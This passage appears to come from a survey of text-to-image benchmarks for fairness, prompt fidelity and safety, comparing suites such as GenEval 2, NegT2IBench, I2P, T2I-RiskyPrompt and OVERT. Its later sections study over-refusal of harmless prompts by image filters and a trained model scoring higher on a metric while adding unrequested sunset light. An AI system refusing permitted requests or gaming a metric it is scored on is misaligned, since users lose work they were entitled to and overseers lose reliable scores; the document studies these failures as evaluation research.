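A builder can use these datasets to test general appeal. They are much less useful for testing fairness, partly because reward models score one image at a time, and partly because training on those scores can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60% of choosers prefer a portrait of a male doctor and 40% prefer an equally good portrait of a female doctor. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the man higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If developers then train an image model to maximise that score, it will draw men nearly every time, unless training also includes a strong enough penalty for straying from the base model. The preference score rises as the share of men grows.

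Preference comparisons have a similar problem with safety. An image that most people like and a few find degrading still wins its comparison, because averaging hides the minority's objection. A forced choice also produces a winner when both images are harmful. This matters in practice because *T2ISafety* draws on Pick-a-Pic for prompts. When a user asks for something violent, the preferred image may well be the one that depicts the violence more convincingly. To learn whether people find an image acceptable, researchers have to ask them separately and record who answered.

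*Qwen-Image-Bench* adds that existing collections of aesthetic ratings have limited cultural diversity. Its solution was to hire 80 art-school graduates as judges, which adds expertise but not necessarily diversity.

### Broad suites from 2025 and 2026

The table below lists the suites a builder is most likely to consider. "Controllability" here means prompt fidelity, the only part of controllability that most suites test. Sizes refer to the test, not to training data.

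| Suite | Year | Fairness | Safety | Controllability | Judge | Size | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEIM | 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | People, CLIP, detectors | 62 scenarios, 26 models | Cited as a predecessor |
| HRS-Bench | 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Existing vision-language models | About 50,000 prompts | Cited as a predecessor |
| *T2ISafety* | 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | ImageGuard | 2,669 prompts, 15 models | Cited in newer safety work |
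| *Qwen-Image-Bench* | 2026 | In name | In name | Yes | Q-Judger | 1,000 prompts in two languages, 18 models | Listed in *WeGenBench* |
| *WeGenBench* | 2026 | No | No | Yes | Vision-language models, text recognition | 4,000 prompts | Too recent |
| DynEval | 2026 | No | No | Yes | DynEval-4B | 36 models | Too recent |
| *T2LSC-Bench* | 2026 | No | No | Yes | Text recognition, vision-language model, some manual review | 1,200 cases, 6 models | Too recent |

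*T2ISafety* classes HRS-Bench (short for "holistic, reliable and scalable") as a fairness benchmark. *WeGenBench*'s comparison has no column for fairness or safety, so it lists HRS-Bench as a test of general semantics. The prompt count above comes from the same comparison and is best treated as approximate, because the comparison credits *Qwen-Image-Bench* with 5,000 prompts, five times the actual number.

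The word "holistic" is also used loosely. *DynEval* describes its evaluation as holistic in its subtitle, but Baiju, Shikarkhane and colleagues (2026) test only prompt fidelity and image quality. They introduce a small judge model that writes its own questions for each image, trained on data that a larger model produced without human labels. They also generated 500,000 images, giving harder prompts to stronger models and making one image per prompt. This is a sensible way to collect varied errors for training a judge, but it means the images can't be used to rank the models.

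For controllability, *WeGenBench* is the more useful source of prompts. It tags each prompt with the abilities it requires, such as spatial relations or binding a colour to the right object. Of its 1,000 general English prompts, 20.3% are tagged for negation, which tests whether a model leaves out what the user doesn't want. Half of the suite's 4,000 prompts concern text inside the image.

Some newer suites cover only safety, but in more depth. *FVH-Bench* (2026) addresses harm beyond overtly harmful imagery, and *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) addresses cultural blind spots in safety tests. They will help with the safety part of a shared benchmark, but they add to the number of separate suites.

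### Has anyone scored the same models on all three?

HEIM tested 26 models for fairness, safety and controllability under one protocol in 2023, and *Qwen-Image-Bench* does the same, at least formally, for 18 recent models, including GPT Image 2. The table could give the impression that no benchmark does this. *Qwen-Image-Bench* deserves a closer look because it is current and comes with a public judge.

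*Qwen-Image-Bench* has 56 criteria, two on fairness and one on safety. Its judge marks each image as a fail (0 points), a pass (60) or excellent (100). Nearly every model scores about 60 on both fairness and safety, meaning that almost every image gets a pass. The paper attributes this to developers across the industry training their models to respect the same values.

These scores could also have less flattering explanations. The prompts come from professional creative work and were not designed to provoke harmful images. The judge also assesses social bias one image at a time, by checking whether the image links a gender to a profession. A thousand pictures of female nurses could each pass, so a heavily skewed model would probably score about 60 too. The judge's high agreement with human experts doesn't validate its fairness and safety scores, because the experts rated broad areas of quality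 and not those criteria separately.

The near-constant fairness and safety scores also partly mask differences between models in world knowledge. The suite groups all three under Real-world Fidelity and averages whichever apply to a prompt. When all three apply, a 30-point gap in world knowledge becomes a 10-point gap in the average.

Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) offer a better template for joint reporting in a smaller study, *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models*. They ran five systems, including SDXL and FLUX, under many settings and plotted fairness against CLIPScore. They kept only the settings that no other setting beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. Most default settings were not among them, so users could have had more fairness, more fidelity or both by changing a few parameter values. Their fairness measure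 is normalised entropy, H / log n, which equals 1 minus the *T2ISafety* score when the target is an equal mix. Results from the two could therefore be converted into each other if the groups, prompts and judge were the same. The study has no safety test, and CLIPScore is a crude measure of fidelity, but the method would extend to three axes.

Existing work has covered fairness, safety and controllability in a single benchmark, but builders still need a test of current models that has, for each property, prompts that can provoke a failure and a judge that can detect it. The test should also be run in full on both the base model and its aligned version. HEIM comes closest to this comparison by testing Safe Stable Diffusion at four strengths, but its models and judges are now out of date.

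HEIM, *T2ISafety* and *Qwen-Image-Bench* also have no score for over-refusal, and *T2LSC-Bench* (2026) shows how an evaluation can miss it. This suite tests control over individual parts of an image, including written text, and planned 7,200 images from six models. Providers' filters blocked prompts about a Disney storefront, which left 40 images missing: 24 from GPT-image-1.5 and 16 from Qwen-Image-2.0. The filters were probably working as the providers intended, but a user who wanted the storefront would see a failure of control. The scores cover only the remaining 7,160 images, so they don't reflect these refusals.

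## Measuring controllability

When a filter blocks a request for a picture of a harmless storefront, the user has no control over the result. Most failures are smaller, such as a picture with four dogs instead of three, or a red cup when the user asked for any colour but red. A model can follow one kind of instruction well and another badly, so a benchmark has to test at least four kinds separately.

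- Putting things in: objects, their attributes, their number and the relations between them. Several tests work well, and most published results concern this part.
- Leaving things out. A usable test appeared in 2026, though it covers only attributes and relations.
- Following an input other than text, such as a reference image, a layout or a pose. Reference images have a recent test. Layout and pose are easy to check, but papers on them tend to use their own data.
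- Changing one element and leaving the rest alone. Research on image editing has ways to check this, but suites for text-to-image models rarely include them.

Controllability also includes whether a model depicts people with the gender or ethnicity stated in the prompt, but this is easier to interpret next to the fairness results.

### Turning a prompt into questions

TIFA, the test that exposed hidden losses in safety-aligned models, is only as good as its questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, describe how it writes, filters and answers them, here for "a photo of three dogs":

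1. A language model, GPT-3, extracts the elements of the prompt ("photo", "three", "dogs"). It works from 15 examples that the team annotated by hand.
2. It puts each element into one of 12 categories, such as animal or counting.
3. It writes two questions per element. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4.
4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The program discards questions on which the two models disagree.
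5. A vision model answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the share it gets right.

People checked 1,000 questions that had passed the filter and found only 7 unreasonable. The scores have a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

The fixed TIFA suite takes about half of its prompts from COCO captions and the rest from three earlier prompt sets. This mix determines how much each question category counts toward the total score. About 30% of the questions concern objects and only 4% counting, so a model that got every count wrong would lose only about four points. A benchmark should therefore report a score for each category as well as the total.

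TIFA treats its questions as independent, so it can give credit for things that aren't in the picture. Suppose the prompt is "three brown dogs and a black cat" and the picture shows a black cat on a brown rug, with no dogs. A vision model may well answer yes when asked whether the dogs are brown. The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) of Jaemin Cho and colleagues (2023) avoids giving credit for that answer by recording which atoms depend on others. "Three" and "brown" depend on "dogs", "one" and "black" depend on "cat", and a relation such as "next to" would depend on both animals. Because the dogs are missing, DSG also marks their number and colour as wrong, and the picture scores 3 of the 6 atoms counted earlier instead of 4.

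VQAScore uses one question for the whole prompt instead of splitting it into parts. The score is the probability that a vision model answers "Yes" to, for example, "Does this image show three brown dogs and a black cat?" This works for any prompt and avoids errors in question writing, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt the image failed to match.

It is less clear whether one question about the whole prompt or separate questions about its parts give more accurate scores. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on pictures that people had marked as correct or faulty. VQAScore, which asks a single question, gave the correct picture the higher score in 92.4% of pairs, and TIFA, which asks separate questions, did so in 91.6%. For prompts with negations, separate questions work much better. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured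 agreement with people by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect. With the same vision model as judge, κ was 48.2 for one question about the whole prompt and 69.7 for separate questions.

### GenEval 2 and the arithmetic of long prompts

The original GenEval has 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, colour, count, position, and colours assigned to two objects. Counts go no higher than four. A later human audit found that leading models get nearly all of these prompts right, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

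Kamath and colleagues kept the templates but made the prompts longer. Each prompt in GenEval 2 names one to three kinds of object, and each kind can have a count and an attribute. A relation or the word "and" joins them. The vocabulary has 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), 9 relations and counts from two to seven. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms: two objects, two attributes, two counts and one relation. There are 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms.

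The word "a" doesn't count as an atom, so "three brown dogs and a black cat" has five atoms instead of six, and no question checks whether the image shows a second cat. The share of atoms a model gets right therefore depends partly on how a suite defines them.

For the results at release, annotators checked every atom in images covering half of the benchmark. Qwen-Image did best, getting every atom right for 35.8% of prompts, after GPT-4o had rewritten the prompts to add detail. Without rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did best, with 31.0%. Both scores are low for such basic content, although Qwen-Image got 85.3% of the individual atoms right.

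Most of that gap arises because a prompt succeeds only if all its atoms do. If each atom succeeds independently with probability p, a prompt with n atoms succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per atom, a 3-atom prompt succeeds 86% of the time and a 10-atom prompt 60%. For Qwen-Image's per-atom rate of 85.3%, with equal numbers of prompts at each of the eight lengths, the formula gives a prompt success rate of 38%, close to the actual 35.8%.

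Assuming independence overestimates scores on the longest prompts, however. The same calculation gives about 20% for ten atoms, whereas Kamath and colleagues report that four leading models average close to zero on the most complex prompts. This is probably because a long prompt has to contain several counts and relations, which are the hardest atoms. Qwen-Image, for example, gets 99% of objects right but only 60% of relative positions. The same model would score much better on a suite with more short prompts, so results by prompt length are more useful than the average.

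### What the choice of mean rewards

Kamath and colleagues also introduced Soft-TIFA, the automatic score for GenEval 2. Because the templates are known, a program can write exactly one question per atom, with no language model that might miss something. Soft-TIFA then uses the probability pᵢ that the vision model assigns to the correct answer, instead of a plain right or wrong. There are two ways to average over the N atoms of a picture:

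Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The benchmark score is the ordinary average of these values over all pictures.

A picture whose three atoms score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an arithmetic mean of 0.63 and a geometric mean of 0.43. A second picture that scores 0.6 on every atom has a mean of 0.60 either way, so it ranks below the first picture under the arithmetic mean and above it under the geometric mean. Developers who train for the arithmetic mean can therefore neglect the hardest atom and still score well, while those who train for the geometric mean gain most by improving the weakest.

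Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the atom scores to estimate the share of atoms a model gets right, and the geometric mean to estimate the share of prompts it gets entirely right. The geometric mean ranks correct pictures above faulty ones slightly more reliably (94.5% of pairs against 93.0%), but it is not the percentage of correct prompts. People would reject a picture whose atoms score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, yet its geometric mean is still 0.43. The same fault also lowers the score less in a longer prompt. With nine atoms at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.72. This helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image has a geometric mean of 44.6 out of 100 although people accepted only 31.0% of its pictures.

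### GenEval 2 scores since its release

Most later scores come from papers that train open models. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) and *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing et al., 2026) both start from Qwen-Image-2512, a newer version of Qwen-Image. *PE-OPSD* (Lin, Cai et al., 2026) tests how prompt rewriting affects Z-Image-Turbo.

| Model | Score | What the score means | Reported by |
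|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, rewritten prompts | 35.8 | Prompts fully right, judged by people | Kamath and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8 | Prompts fully right, judged by people | Kamath and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 33.8 | Geometric mean | Kamath and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 32.6 | Geometric mean | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31.8 | Geometric mean | Li and colleagues |
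| Qwen-Image-2512, further training | 49.0 | Geometric mean | Li and colleagues |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 34.1 | Geometric mean | Lin and colleagues |
| Z-Image-Turbo, rewritten prompts | 49.2 | Geometric mean | Lin and colleagues |

The 35.8 and 49.0 figures measure different things, so the rise between them does not show progress since release. By geometric mean, Qwen-Image-2512 is no better than its predecessor without further training. Rewriting adds 15 points to Z-Image-Turbo without any training, nearly as much as Li and colleagues' method adds to Qwen-Image-2512, but a weaker version of the same rewriter adds only 4. Anyone reporting a score should therefore name the rewriter or state that none was used.

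A results table in *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) gives Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large a GenEval 2 score of 67.8. This matches the percentage of its atoms that people judged correct in Kamath and colleagues' study, where the model got 14.3% of prompts right. A reader who compared 67.8 with Qwen-Image-2512's geometric mean of 31.8 could mistakenly conclude that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is twice as good.

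*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a harder test that includes the newest closed models. Each of its 801 prompts, written with the help of AI, has at least one demanding condition, such as a compass whose needle points at the setting sun or 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture that fails any of the easy questions, which come first, scores zero. For most hard questions, the judge draws boxes or lines on the picture, and a program counts or measures them. Under strict scoring, which requires every hard condition to hold, Nano Banana Pro leads the image models with 23.9 out of 100, ahead of Seedream 5.0 Pro with 15.1 and GPT-Image-2.5 with 14.9.

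When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrites the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rises to 33.0. On tasks that require a calculation, its score rises from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the rewriter does the calculation and the image model only has to draw the answer. PromptEnhancer-32B, the rewriter used for Z-Image-Turbo's 49.2 on GenEval 2, hardly changes the total here (15.1). A rewriter's benefit on one suite therefore doesn't reliably predict its benefit on another.

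### Leaving out what the user excludes

Negation is hard to test because a model can easily pass by accident. It can satisfy "a cup that is not flying" without understanding "not", since cups rarely fly, and it can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench. Elfatairy and colleagues designed NegT2IBench to limit both problems. Its prompts exclude only what could plausibly appear in the picture, and every object named in the prompt has to be there.

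The suite has 4,800 prompts about 79 kinds of object. They cover colour, material and four types of relation: direction, proximity, relative size and depth. Each prompt combines up to two positive statements with up to two negated ones, which gives eight possible mixtures. Positive and negated prompts have matching objects, so "a red cup" is paired with "a non-red cup". Without such pairs, a low score on negated prompts might only reflect their length.

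The team generated 211,200 pictures, four per prompt with each of eleven model configurations. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one, by 22.7 points on average. FLUX.2-klein-9B had the largest drop, from 72.8% to 29.0%. With two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4% of pictures right. FLUX.2-dev ranked first on single positive statements, with 76.3%, but Janus-Pro-7B ranked first on single negated ones, with 54.8%.

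The problem is clearest for colour, where accuracy falls from 85.0% for prompts such as "a red cup" to 31.3% for the negated versions. The suite uses ten colours, so a model that ignored the colour word and drew all ten equally often would pass about 90% of the negated prompts. Mentioning a colour to exclude it is evidently worse than not mentioning it. Across all categories, 41.5% of failed statements fail because the picture shows exactly what the prompt ruled out.

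The scores for relations are harder to interpret. If two objects are at a similar depth, the judge finds neither in front, so the statement "not in front of" passes. This accounts for more than half of the passes for negated depth (55.5%) and largely explains why depth is the only category where negation seems to help. Elfatairy and colleagues also warn that a model may pass without understanding the negation. They suggest a control prompt that doesn't mention the attribute or relation, but leave it for future work. The control would be worth adding to a shared benchmark, since it needs only a few more pictures.

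Many image models have a separate field for a negative prompt. Anyone who reuses the prompts should leave that field empty, because filling it tests a different control. Questions for a vision model used as a judge should be phrased positively. All eight judges the team tried agreed less with people, by up to 18.8 points of κ, when the question was "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?"

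### Layouts, poses and reference images

Users can also steer some models by drawing boxes where objects should go or by supplying a stick figure for a person's pose. To check a layout, a detector can find each object so that its box can be compared with the requested one. The usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a dog's box is the right size but half its width too far to the right, this ratio is one third. For a pose, a program locates the person's joints in the picture and measures their distance from the stick figure's joints.

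These checks are simpler than judging whether an image matches a sentence, because the input already contains the correct answer as coordinates. A shared benchmark would have to add a fixed set of layouts and poses, a fixed detector and a rule for missing objects. It would also need a separate results table, since many models don't accept layouts or poses as input.

*MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine material from several reference images, with tasks such as merging entities, transferring an attribute or changing an infographic. It covers eleven models and uses Gemini-3-Pro to score the results. GPT-Image-2 leads with 88.8%, followed by Nano Banana Pro with 85.1%. The best open model, FLUX.2, reaches 51.3%. Scores for open models also vary more by task. For example, Qwen-Image-Edit scores 66.9% on merging entities and 39.2% on infographics.

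Google makes both the judge and the Nano Banana models, which is a reason for caution, although an OpenAI model ranked first. The paper also reports scores from a second judge, GPT-5.4. Both judges are closed models that their owners can change or withdraw, which is a greater problem for a benchmark meant for long-term use.

### Changing one thing and nothing else

A user who dislikes only the colour of a cup in a picture wants the model to change that colour and leave everything else the same. To test this, a benchmark needs to mark the region that may change, then measure whether the requested change happened inside it and how similar the rest of the picture is before and after. It needs both measures because a model can preserve the rest by returning the picture untouched, or make the requested change by drawing a new scene with a cup of the right colour.

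Editing benchmarks often test abilities besides control. *GRADE* (2026) sets editing tasks that require knowledge of academic disciplines. Nano Banana Pro reaches 46.2% accuracy on them, and the best open model reaches 2.7%. A low score may reflect gaps in knowledge as much as a lack of control, so *GRADE* can't replace a test of local editing.

For alignment studies, it matters more whether training adds things to pictures that no one requested, which GenEval 2 would not reveal. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 on feedback from a critic model that they had told to include warm sunset light in every scene. Under one training method, sunset light appeared in more than 80% of test pictures, compared with under 3% before. The GenEval 2 score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6, because Soft-TIFA has no question about lighting. A benchmark can detect such additions fairly easily by asking the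 same few questions about the light, setting and style of every picture and comparing the answers for the base model with those for the aligned one.

### Do templated prompts represent real use?

Some evidence suggests that success on prompts few people will need, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", doesn't carry over to other kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with small corrections to short prompts. The model's score rose from 19.6 to 24.8 on GenEval 2 and from 67.3 to 72.1 on GenEval, but fell from 73.1 to 72.6 on OneIG-Bench, where the prompts describe fuller scenes. The training prompts came from the half of GenEval 2 not used for testing, so the model may have learnt to handle that benchmark's template.

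Templates can also miss improvements. GenEval 2 shows no gain from Qwen-Image to Qwen-Image-2512. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, whose prompts come from professional design work, human experts gave the older model 3.04 out of 10 for how well its pictures match the prompts and the newer one 5.62. Their ratings for picture quality rose by a similar amount, though, so better-looking pictures may have influenced both ratings.

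Kamath and colleagues argue that templates make annotation and checking straightforward. Each atom is known in advance, so the questions cover the whole prompt. Templates also exclude prompts that no picture can satisfy, such as one in T2I-CompBench about the rich flavours of an aged wine. The matched pairs in NegT2IBench would be hard to build without templates. Freer prompts are harder to score. In GenOlympiad, each of the 801 tasks needs its own scoring program. When the judge can't locate the objects reliably, the task doesn't count towards that model's score, so models are scored on slightly different sets of tasks.

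The defence of templated suites is mostly convincing for comparing an aligned model with its base model. A templated suite will detect and locate any damage that alignment does to counting or colour binding. Showing that a method makes a model better at following users' instructions also requires a smaller set of real prompts, with the outputs judged by people, and training data that doesn't share the suite's template.

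## Measuring safety

A model that follows prompts closely also follows harmful ones. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on risky prompts and found the highest rates of harmful images mostly among the most capable. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a harmful image for 79.0% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion 3 for 92.3%. Designers of safety tests must decide which harms to include, which prompts to test them with, what counts as a failure, and which figures to report beside the rate of unsafe images.

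### Which harms count

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P, which covers seven kinds of content that might offend, threaten or upset a viewer. Zhang and colleagues instead derived six categories with 14 subcategories from the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies.

| Harm | I2P | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | One category | Explicit, borderline |
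| Violence | One category | Weapons and conflict, blood |
| Shocking or disturbing images | One category | Terrifying, other |
| Illegal activity | One category | Drugs, illegal trade, theft, other |
| Hate and harassment | Two categories | None |
| Self-harm | One category | None |
| Copyright | None | Logos, cartoon characters |
| Politics | None | Political figures, political metaphor |
| Privacy | None | None |

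Company policies cover copyright because infringement exposes companies to lawsuits, which is a different concern from harm to viewers. A benchmark can test whether a model draws copyrighted characters, but it should score this separately from harmful content such as gore.

Privacy is missing from both lists, though *T2ISafety* covers it. Privacy violations are hard to judge from an image alone because they depend on whether the details belong to a real person. *OVERT*, a test of excessive caution by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), treats a prompt for James Bond's driving record as harmless, but the same picture with a real person's details would be a violation. Its judges therefore see the prompt along with the image, and a shared benchmark would have to do the same for privacy.

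Another gap concerns images that look ordinary but help someone do harm, such as forged records or illustrated instructions for something dangerous. *FVH-Bench* has 669 prompts for such images. Eleven current generators refused 2.45% of them on average, and GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. Existing judges also miss most of these images. On 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful, five dedicated safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44.0%, whether given the image alone or with its prompt. ImageGuard, the judge from *T2ISafety*, caught 20.4%. Adding a category to a benchmark therefore usually means adding a judge that can detect its harms, since otherwise generators will appear safer in that category than they are.

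### Harmful requests and innocent prompts

A text-to-image model can produce a harmful picture whether or not the user asked for one. These two cases need separate scores because refusing is a good response to a harmful request, whereas an innocent prompt should produce a harmless picture.

Schramowski and colleagues built the I2P benchmark by searching Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases. For each one, they took the prompts behind up to 250 of the closest images. This yielded 4,703 distinct prompts, selected by how the images looked rather than how the prompts were worded. An automatic toxicity rater flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, so a filter that looks for offensive words would have caught few of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 nevertheless produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal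 activity to 52% for shocking images.

In a separate experiment, Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using prompts that contained only a nationality and the word "body". On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. A total over all prompts would hide the fact that this safety failure is more common for neutral prompts about some nationalities than others.

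*T2I-RiskyPrompt* mostly tests harmful requests. The team collected 12,251 candidate prompts, had language models rewrite them to make the risky content clear, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated four images per prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX, and discarded prompts whose images lacked the intended content. The final suite has 6,432 prompts, each with a note of what makes the resulting images risky.

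### One model, two verdicts

The supplement to the preprint *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) compares the two suites on the four categories they share: sexual content, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity. The team generated one image per prompt with the same seed and used the same two detectors throughout. The table shows the share of risky images for six of the eight models.

| Model | I2P | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* |
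|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 33.6% | 69.0% |
| SDXL | 28.6% | 60.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 32.1% | 78.5% |
| FLUX | 23.1% | 75.8% |
| HiDream | 22.4% | 76.5% |
| Janus Pro | 57.4% | 85.3% |

FLUX looks about ten points safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P but nearly seven points less safe on the newer *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. HiDream has the lowest rate of unsafe images of all eight models on I2P and the fourth highest on *T2I-RiskyPrompt*.

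The way the team selected prompts could explain part of the reversal. They kept prompts that worked on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which raises the rates for these two models. But HiDream was not used to select prompts and its rate rises just as much, so there must be another reason. The most likely reason is that newer models are better at drawing what a clear request describes, whereas I2P's vague prompts leave more to the model's defaults.

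Zhang and colleagues consider the vagueness of I2P prompts a defect. They measured perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and got 2,587 for I2P against 86 for their own prompts. They argue that the older prompts often produce risky images through ambiguity and chance, which makes them unreliable for testing safety. This criticism is fair for tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. But real users write untidy prompts, so I2P is a better guide to what they will be shown than prompts cleaned up by a language model. A benchmark should include both kinds of prompt and never average their scores.

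### Harm that depends on the viewer's culture

A gesture, number or item of clothing can be an insult in one country and mean nothing elsewhere. *CuRSE-Bench* collects such cases in 10,709 prompts for six regions, based on documented symbols and practices. A native speaker from the region reviewed every prompt. Another 2,648 prompts serve as controls and describe harms that anyone would recognise. The ten categories include privacy, politics and religion.

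The team used one language model to score each prompt from 0 to 10 under seven instructions. Six gave the model the role and background knowledge of an expert on one region, and the seventh gave it no cultural role. On the culture-specific prompts, the judge for the relevant region gave an average of 7.74, and the judge without a role gave 6.92. The two differed by only 0.02 on the controls, so the regional judges were not simply harsher. In another test, the East Asian judge scored its region's prompts higher with its own background knowledge (7.67) than with none (7.45) or with Europe's (7.16).

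A gap of 0.82 points is modest and wouldn't always change a pass into a fail. The true gap may be larger, because the team told every judge which kind of harm to look for, a hint judges don't get in ordinary use. A bigger limitation is that the judges are simulated experts who read a breakdown of the prompt, not people looking at pictures. All the prompts are in English, and the suite leaves out Africa, Central Asia and Oceania. The suite is therefore better suited to finding blind spots in a judge than to ranking image models.

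### What counts as a failure

Even when the harms and prompts are fixed, the rule for counting failures can change the result substantially. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, counted each one separately, and flagged nudity only if the genitals were exposed. Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt in their main test and failed the prompt if either was risky. They also have a category for borderline pornography. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 69.0% in their comparison with I2P and 79.0% in their main test. Both use the same suite, but the main test uses all 14 subcategories, a second image and a different judge.

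An average can also hide how bad the worst prompts are. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that someone who generates ten images for each of 25 I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 should expect about 96% of the images from at least one prompt to be inappropriate. For a product, this figure may matter more than the average of 39%.

A low rate of flagged images may consist mostly of false positives. The strongest setting of their safety method reduced the average to 9%, roughly the rate at which they believe their detectors flag acceptable images. Researchers can't use results near that level to rank methods until they correct for the detectors' errors.

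### Refusals and the denominator

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 risky prompts to a model and requests one image for each. The model refuses 600 prompts and returns 400 images, of which 40 are unsafe.

40 / 1,000 = 4% of prompts

40 / 400 = 10% of images returned

Now suppose that a second model refuses nothing and returns 60 unsafe images. Its unsafe rate is 6% both per prompt and per image. The first model therefore has the lower rate per prompt, which estimates how often a risky request succeeds, but the higher rate per image, which estimates how often a returned image is harmful. A paper should report the number of prompts sent, refusals, technical errors, images returned and unsafe images, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

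The rate per image has a further problem, because the 400 prompts that the first model answered are not a random sample of the 1,000. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests overall and 44.0% of those about race, compared with 0.3% overall for GPT Image 2. *IMPLICIT-Bench* acknowledges that Nano Banana 2's average bias score is therefore based on different prompts from the other models' scores. Testers can add a comparison limited to prompts that every model answered, but this excludes the prompts that models were most likely to refuse.

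The denominator of a published figure isn't always easy to verify. *FVH-Bench* reports refusals as a share of all prompts and harm as a share of the images it assessed. For GPT Image 2, it gives a refusal rate of 5.38% and says that 94.62% of images scored above 4 out of 5 for harmful content. These add up to exactly 100%, which may be a coincidence but would also happen if the second figure were a share of all prompts and every returned image had scored above 4. Readers could tell which is the case if they had the raw counts.

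### Over-refusal belongs beside the unsafe rate

A model that refuses every prompt has an unsafe rate of zero, and less extreme over-refusal can also look like progress. Zhang and colleagues combined four filters and reduced Stable Diffusion 1.4's unsafe rate on their suite from 79.0% to 8.9%. One filter was a list of keywords they had compiled for the suite's categories. They compared the rates only on risky prompts, so the result doesn't show how many harmless prompts containing the same words the filters would block.

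*OVERT* tests whether systems refuse harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the game Minecraft. It has 4,600 of these prompts in nine categories, two of which concern privacy, and a companion set of 1,785 harmful prompts in the same categories. Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on 1,800 of the harmless prompts and on the harmful set. For DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, which they had to check by hand, they used 100 prompts per category instead of about 200.

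| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The last column counts both refusals and harmless images as safe outcomes. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT clearly scores best in this column, but it also refused half of the harmless prompts, which the column doesn't show. The two DALL-E rows also show that results depend heavily on how the model is accessed. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT uses the same filters with stricter settings.

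They report a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety and call the trade-off fundamental, but the results in their table are a little more encouraging. Through its API, DALL-E 3 refuses fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro and still has more safe outcomes, which lowers the rank correlation of the five averages to 0.7. In some categories, better filtering would reduce over-refusal and improve safety at the same time. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refuses 72.5% of the harmless prompts and only 58.4% of the harmful ones, so its filter does worse than one that refused prompts at random.

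The team wanted borderline prompts and kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Some of the prompts may also deserve a refusal. A human check of 100 prompts per category found that more than 92% of those labelled harmless in each category were harmless.

*OVERT* counts only missing or blacked-out images as over-refusals. A model that draws something else after concept removal would therefore score close to zero, although altering the image for a harmless prompt is also over-refusal. Evaluators can test for this by requesting harmless subjects close to the removed concept (classical sculpture or swimwear, if the concept was nudity) and checking whether the images match the prompts.

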